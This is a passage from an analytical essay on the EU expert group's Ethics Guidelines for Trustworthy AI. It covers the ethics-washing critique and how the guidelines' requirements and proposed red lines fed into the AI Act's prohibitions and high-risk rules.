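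Some commenters on the group's December draft thought that it mixed up ethics and law in a way that suggested ethics washing. The group responded by repeating its disclaimer that the Guidelines were no substitute for regulation. The disclaimer commits the group as a whole to that position, but it doesn't show what individual members hoped to gain, and a company could still cite a voluntary code as a reason to do without a law.

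The pilot of the assessment list fits Metzinger's suspicion better than the pause does. Bonefeld-Dahl welcomed it as a way to "avoid unforeseen consequences of policy making", and Smuha praised the EU for testing the list instead of "rushing into a regulatory process". Both comments imply that legislators should wait until the test is over.

The Commission published its White Paper on AI, which proposed binding rules, in February 2020, five months before ALTAI was ready. In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, complained that the White Paper had come "too soon" and that the Commission had not waited for the group's final results. They concluded that the ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf". By then their grievance was that the Commission had gone ahead without the ethicists,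 which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the ethicists' work had been holding it back.

Delay is the least supported of the three parts of the charge, though some companies may well have hoped for it. Metzinger told Forschung & Lehre that companies stage "pseudo-debates" to buy time and threaten to leave Europe if anyone regulates them. Christoph Lütge, who headed a Facebook-funded ethics centre in Munich that Metzinger had attacked, took the opposite view, telling Times Higher Education that a company's motives may be questionable but only the outcome counts. The ethics work did not keep the EU from legislating. However, Metzinger defines ethics washing by its aim, so a failed attempt at delay would still count.

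Access Now took a position between the two. It supported the Guidelines' values and thought basing them on human rights would make them easier to turn into law. It also believed the group's composition had given industry too much influence, and it urged the Commission to set the red lines itself.

### The objection to "trustworthy AI"

Metzinger also called the Guidelines' central term, trustworthy AI, "conceptual nonsense". He argued that only people can be trustworthy or untrustworthy, and that robust AI would make an untrustworthy government or corporation more effective at behaving unethically. He concluded that the term's real purpose was to develop future markets.

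The philosophical objection rests on the idea that trust requires a human quality that machines lack. We rely on bridges, for example, without thinking they could betray us. According to *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (2022), which traces the history of this idea, people who ignore it may assign responsibility to things that cannot bear it. A hospital might then blame "the AI" for a mistake instead of asking who bought the system and who decided to rely on it.

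The group answered the objection by adding a paragraph to its final text. The paragraph, which Smuha quotes, explains that trustworthiness covers "all actors and processes" around a system throughout its life cycle. On this reading, a robust system used by an abusive government is not trustworthy AI, because that use is neither lawful nor ethical. This answers Metzinger's example, but a marketing risk remains, since a company can label a product "trustworthy" while customers know nothing about the people behind it.

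Metzinger later became more favourable to the term "trustworthy AI". In 2020 he and Coeckelbergh still saw conceptual problems in it but called the Commission's emphasis on trustworthiness "ethically laudable". In 2021 he suggested combining "Trustworthy AI made in Europe" with climate protection to help Europe stand out in global competition, although he had earlier accused the group of using the term to build markets.

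In *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024) explain that the vagueness of "trustworthy AI" was useful because it let groups with different aims unite behind the term. They call it an "empty signifier", the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's concept for a word whose meaning stays open in this way. "Sustainability" similarly unites people who want greener growth and people who want less growth. Stamboliev and Christiaens argue that in the Guidelines, "lawful" stands for the legal experts, "ethical" for the ethicists and "robust" for industry, so each group can support trustworthy AI while meaning something different by it.

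Stamboliev and Christiaens do not regard the term as pointless, since a coalition needs a common language, but they argue from a close reading of the text that industry's demands prevail over ethics. Ethicists then have to choose between giving industry their approval and opposing it openly. This helps to explain how Metzinger could sign the Guidelines and denounce them within weeks. But a close reading cannot establish who was responsible for the text's balance. Stamboliev and Christiaens also treat ethicists and industry as separate camps, while acknowledging that the two overlap in practice. They overlapped a good deal in this group. Bergmann helped to draft the red lines, while Dignum and Floridi reportedly opposed Metzinger on long-term risks.

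## How the Guidelines fed into the AI Act

The expert group returned to the question of forbidden uses in its Policy and Investment Recommendations, which advise the EU institutions and national governments. It released them on 26 June 2019, eleven weeks after the Guidelines.

### What the group recommended in June 2019

The group was firmest about mass scoring, which it wanted the EU to ban. Its advice on surveillance was more qualified. It said governments should refrain from "disproportionate" surveillance. VentureBeat's *EU AI experts urge nations to avoid mass surveillance* (2019) quotes its warning that a pervasive system would be "extremely dangerous if pushed to extreme levels". Engadget's *Experts urge EU to ban AI-designed social credit ranking systems* (2019) reports that the group also wanted the EU to counter commercial surveillance.

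The group's advice on autonomous weapons was to "monitor and restrict" their development, according to *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by ALLAI, an organisation that three group members founded. Metzinger's subgroup had wanted to rule out even research on such weapons. The group also asked for a rule requiring AI systems to disclose that they are not human.

The term "red lines" also returned in the group's second report. *EU High Level Expert Group on AI launches policy recommendations* (Hasselbalch, 2019) quotes recommendation 29.3, which calls for a standing dialogue with affected stakeholders to "define red lines". Industry members had reportedly refused to allow the term in the Guidelines, but the group could accept it as a subject for later discussion. Hasselbalch, a member of the group, used the second report to answer the charge of ethics washing.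 She wrote that the topics had only changed title, which had never concerned her much as long as they stayed in, and that they needed regulation and research as well as an ethics code. Her answer is persuasive on scoring, since the second report calls for a ban that the Guidelines lack, but the group still had not asked for a ban on weapons.

Fanny Hidvegi, another member, welcomed the ban on scoring but wrote in Access Now's *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* that "clarity on safeguards, red lines, and enforcement mechanisms" was still missing. The ban's scope was also unclear. An article that Access Now reposted asked whether it would apply to insurers, creditors and social media platforms.

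For other uses, the group proposed rules in proportion to risk. It said legislators should consider a compulsory assessment for systems that could significantly affect people's lives, according to a law firm summary, Inside Privacy's *Two new developments from the EU High Level Working Group on AI* (2019). Ní Cheallacháin's *An EU Approach to AI* (2019) notes that the group also warned against prescriptive regulation that might hold back innovation.

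### The White Paper and the "fig leaf"

On 19 February 2020 the Commission published its White Paper on AI, a consultation document that proposed binding requirements for high-risk systems. The requirements covered training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight. An application would generally count as high-risk only if both its sector and its use were risky.

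Metzinger and Coeckelbergh complained in Tagesspiegel Background that the Commission had written the paper without direct input from the group. Nobody had sent the members a copy, so they read about it in the press. The Commission had ignored their proposal for 720 professorships in AI ethics, one for every major European university. It had also left out autonomous weapons, although the European Parliament had voted 566 to 47 for negotiations on a ban. They called the group's few ethicists a "fig leaf" because of this treatment.

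The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2020) gives the group more credit, describing the June recommendations as the basis for the White Paper. The Commission could have used the group's texts without consulting its members again, and the White Paper's overlap with the seven requirements suggests that it did. The ethicists therefore had more influence on the high-risk rules than their article implies. They had less influence on prohibitions, since the White Paper proposed none.

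A version leaked in January 2020 had suggested a five-year moratorium on facial recognition in public spaces, but the published paper called only for a "broad European debate". Michael Veale, a digital policy lecturer at University College London, told MIT Technology Review that the Commission often takes more extreme positions in early drafts as a tactic. The moratorium may therefore not have been another red line lost to lobbying.

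Metzinger and Coeckelbergh thought the paper's strongest proposal was to check products before they reach the market. They objected mainly to its crude division between high-risk and low-risk sectors, which they called a possible "Trojan horse" because anything not labelled high-risk could enter Europe unchecked. The Commission later replaced the sector test with a list of specific uses. This partly met their objection, though systems with unlisted uses are still exempt from most of the duties.

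### From the 2021 proposal to the 2024 Act

Prohibitions returned in the spring of 2021. EPIC's *Draft EU AI Regulation Would Ban Social Scoring, Limit 'High-Risk' Uses* (2021) describes a leaked draft that would ban social scoring and harmful manipulation, require that people be told when they are dealing with AI, and require prior authorisation for remote biometric identification. The Commission's official proposal of 21 April 2021 went further and proposed prohibiting real-time biometric identification by police in public spaces, with exceptions. Parliament and the member states then negotiated the final text, and the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

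Article 5 of the Act's 2024 text prohibits selling or using AI in the EU for eight practices, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build databases, and emotion recognition at work and in schools. A company that breaks these prohibitions risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The second device allows high-risk systems on conditions. These systems include safety components of products such as machinery, and systems for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must assess whether the system conforms with the Act before putting it on the market, and must monitor it afterwards. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario,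 2026) examines this condition in detail, and gives the example of a hospital triage system that its provider retrains every night, until the doctors no longer regard it as the system that was certified.

For most of the listed uses, providers carry out the assessment themselves, as they do with ALTAI. But under the Act they must also sign a declaration of conformity and keep documents that the authorities can demand.

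### The seven requirements in the Act

The Act turns some of the seven requirements into legal duties almost whole and others only in part.

| Requirement | Binding duties, mainly for high-risk systems | What stayed outside or voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People must be able to understand, override and stop the system (Article 14). Organisations that use it must appoint competent overseers (Article 26). | Wider support for people's autonomy, apart from the bans on manipulation and exploitation |
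| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management (Article 9); accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Little |
| Privacy and data governance | Relevant and sufficiently representative data (Article 10) | Privacy, which mostly remains a matter for data protection law |
| Transparency | Documentation, logs and instructions (Articles 11 to 13); an explanation of certain decisions (Article 86) | Openness about the business model |
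| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in data (Article 10); accessibility (Article 16) | Consultation of affected people and diverse development teams |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Very little, though providers of general-purpose models must document energy use | Most of the requirement |
| Accountability | Quality management, monitoring and incident reports (Articles 17, 72 and 73); a right to complain (Article 85) | Compensation, which depends on other laws |

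The parts of the Guidelines that became binding are mostly those an engineer can document and an inspector can check. A company can produce a log or the results of an accuracy test, but certifying that a system is good for society is much harder. Even on fairness, where the Guidelines ask developers to choose and justify a definition, the Act more narrowly requires providers to look for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination.

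The Act mentions the Guidelines in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law but impose no duties. Under recital 7, the rules for high-risk systems should take the Guidelines into account. Recital 27 lists all seven requirements, calls them "non-binding ethical principles", and recommends them as a basis for codes of conduct. Recital 165 encourages companies to apply elements of the Guidelines voluntarily, whether or not their systems are high-risk.

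Article 95 is the legal basis for those codes, which are voluntary for companies. The Commission's AI Office and the member states must encourage them. The codes should have clear objectives and indicators of progress, and they may cover the Guidelines, energy efficiency, inclusive design and the protection of vulnerable people.

Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 included an article of general principles for all AI systems. The article's headings match six of the seven requirements, and it would have obliged companies to make their "best efforts" to follow the principles. The negotiators dropped the article, but the principles remain in recital 27. Recitals are not binding, so for systems outside the high-risk list the Guidelines are about as voluntary as they were in 2019.

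### The four red lines in law

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some social scoring, in which AI systems evaluate people over time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. A score is prohibited if it leads to bad treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. The Commission's proposal covered only scoring by public authorities. The Act also covers scoring by companies, which the Guidelines had already listed as a concern.

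The hypothetical city with a conduct score for public housing would probably break this rule, because the score draws on social media posts, which have nothing to do with housing. Letting residents opt out would not make the scheme lawful, because the Act has no exception for consent. The Act is therefore much stricter than the Guidelines. However, its proportionality test still requires some of the weighing that a red line is meant to exclude, so the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls the prohibition "contextual".

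On automated identification, Metzinger's subgroup got much less than it had proposed. The ban covers only real-time remote identification by law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces. Even there, police may use it for three purposes:

- to search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack;
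- to find suspects in serious crimes that the Act lists.

Before police can use live biometric identification, a member state must pass a law that allows it, and a court or independent authority must approve each case. In an emergency, police can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours. Identification from recorded footage is a high-risk use with its own safeguards. The ban on live identification does not cover private companies, which must comply with data protection law instead.

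The AI Act follows the proposal on disguised AI more closely than the others. Article 50 requires providers to design systems that interact with people so that those people are informed they are dealing with AI, whereas under the Guidelines they might have had to ask. The Act makes exceptions where this is obvious and for some systems authorised by law to detect crime.

Article 2 of the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In Forschung & Lehre, Metzinger blamed the arms lobby for this, but a legal explanation is at least as likely, since the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and the EU has historically had limited powers over defence.

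The EU came closest to his red line on weapons research through its budget. In 2019, SIPRI reports, members of the European Parliament made their approval of the European Defence Fund conditional on its not financing research and development on lethal autonomous weapons. The condition covers only EU money, so national governments can still pay for such research.

### A fraud score for benefit claimants

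A welfare agency might use AI to score claimants' fraud risk and suspend payments to those with the highest scores. Similar systems are already in use in Europe. Human Rights Watch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Regulation Should Ban Social Scoring* (2023) describes government systems that flag people for fraud investigations, and an Austrian algorithm that controls jobseekers' access to support.

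Under the Guidelines, the agency would treat the case as a conflict between preventing fraud and protecting claimants' privacy and autonomy. It would test the system for bias, let staff override the score, and give claimants a way to challenge it. *Ethics Guidelines for AI* (Gasparotti and Hoffmann, 2019) criticizes the Guidelines for providing too few examples of how to resolve such conflicts and for not defining how much discretion the staff should have. As a result, even a careless agency could claim to have followed them.

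Under the Act, whether a scoring system is prohibited can depend on the data it uses. For example, the Commission's guidelines of February 2025 treat a welfare agency's fraud-risk score as prohibited if it is based on facts with no apparent connection to fraud, such as a spouse's nationality or behaviour on social media. If the agency used only declared income and payment records, the system would probably be lawful but high-risk, because the Act classifies systems that help to grant, reduce or revoke essential public benefits as high-risk.

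The agency would then have to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, register its use in an EU database, train the people who oversee it, and tell claimants it is being used. A claimant who lost money could demand an explanation of the score's role in the decision. But each member state decides whether and how much its public bodies can be fined, so the agency might face a smaller penalty than a company, or none.

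Critics think the ban should reach further. *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era* (Genicot, 2025) explains that legislators had China's Social Credit System in mind and did not intend to prohibit European practices such as scoring for social fraud. Human Rights Watch argues that procedural safeguards cannot repair systems built on mass data collection and discriminatory profiling, which is an argument for a red line in the original sense. AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on automated decisions, asked the Commission to apply the ban to existing welfare systems. It also warned that an agency might escape the Act by replacing AI with fixed rules that do the same harm.

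AlgorithmWatch gave the example of SyRI, a Dutch system that linked government records to find possible welfare fraud. It said the system appeared simple and explainable but had devastating consequences. A court in The Hague stopped SyRI in February 2020 because it violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The claimants won without an AI law, but only after the state had used the system on them.

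### What applies in late 2026

The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, and the rules on fines since 2 August 2025. Many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that enforce the Act. In 2025, Hungary allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned events, including Budapest Pride. Civil society groups argued that this broke the Act's ban on real-time identification. Whether it did depends partly on how quickly police compare the images, since the ban does not cover later searches of recorded footage.

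The duty to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system took effect on 2 August 2026. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to start on the same day for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. They also agreed to add a ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

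The expert group published its requirements first and left the red lines for later discussion, whereas the Act's prohibitions took effect almost three years before the delayed date for most of its requirements. The Act gives public authorities until August 2030 to comply for high-risk systems they already use.

### Ethical backbone or product safety law

The best evidence that the Guidelines are the main basis of the Act is the explanatory memorandum to the 2021 proposal, where the Commission wrote that the requirements for high-risk systems derived from the Guidelines and that organisations had already tested them in the pilot. Smuha had already described the group's call for compulsory duties in 2019 as a translation of its requirements into binding regulation. Ferrario also treats trustworthiness as central. On his account, a conformity assessment records a system's purpose and the commitments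 it must meet, such as accuracy, fairness and explainability, and later monitoring checks whether it still meets them.

Those who take the opposing view point out that the Act's conformity assessments, CE marks, technical standards and market inspections come from EU law on goods such as toys and machinery, which is older than the expert group. The legal scholars Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit describe the Act as an attempt to protect fundamental rights with the tools of product safety, and they expect the two to fit together badly. An inspector can test whether a lift carries its stated load, but whether a score used to decide benefits discriminates depends on who uses it and on whom. Smuha herself, writing with other scholars in 2021, criticised the Commission's proposal for neglecting transparency, accountability and public participation. The final Act addresses part of that criticism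 by adding rights to complain and to receive an explanation.

Product safety law better describes how the Act operates, but the Guidelines account for much of what providers have to check. Calling the Guidelines the Act's "backbone" still overstates their role, because most of the seven requirements were already common in other codes and the Commission might have produced a similar list without the group. The word fits the prohibitions least well, since the Guidelines contained no ban on scoring for the Act to adopt.

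The Act's harmonised technical standards also matter, because a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. Engineers will consult them to find out how accurate a system must be or how to test for bias. Business holds most of the seats on the committee that drafts them.
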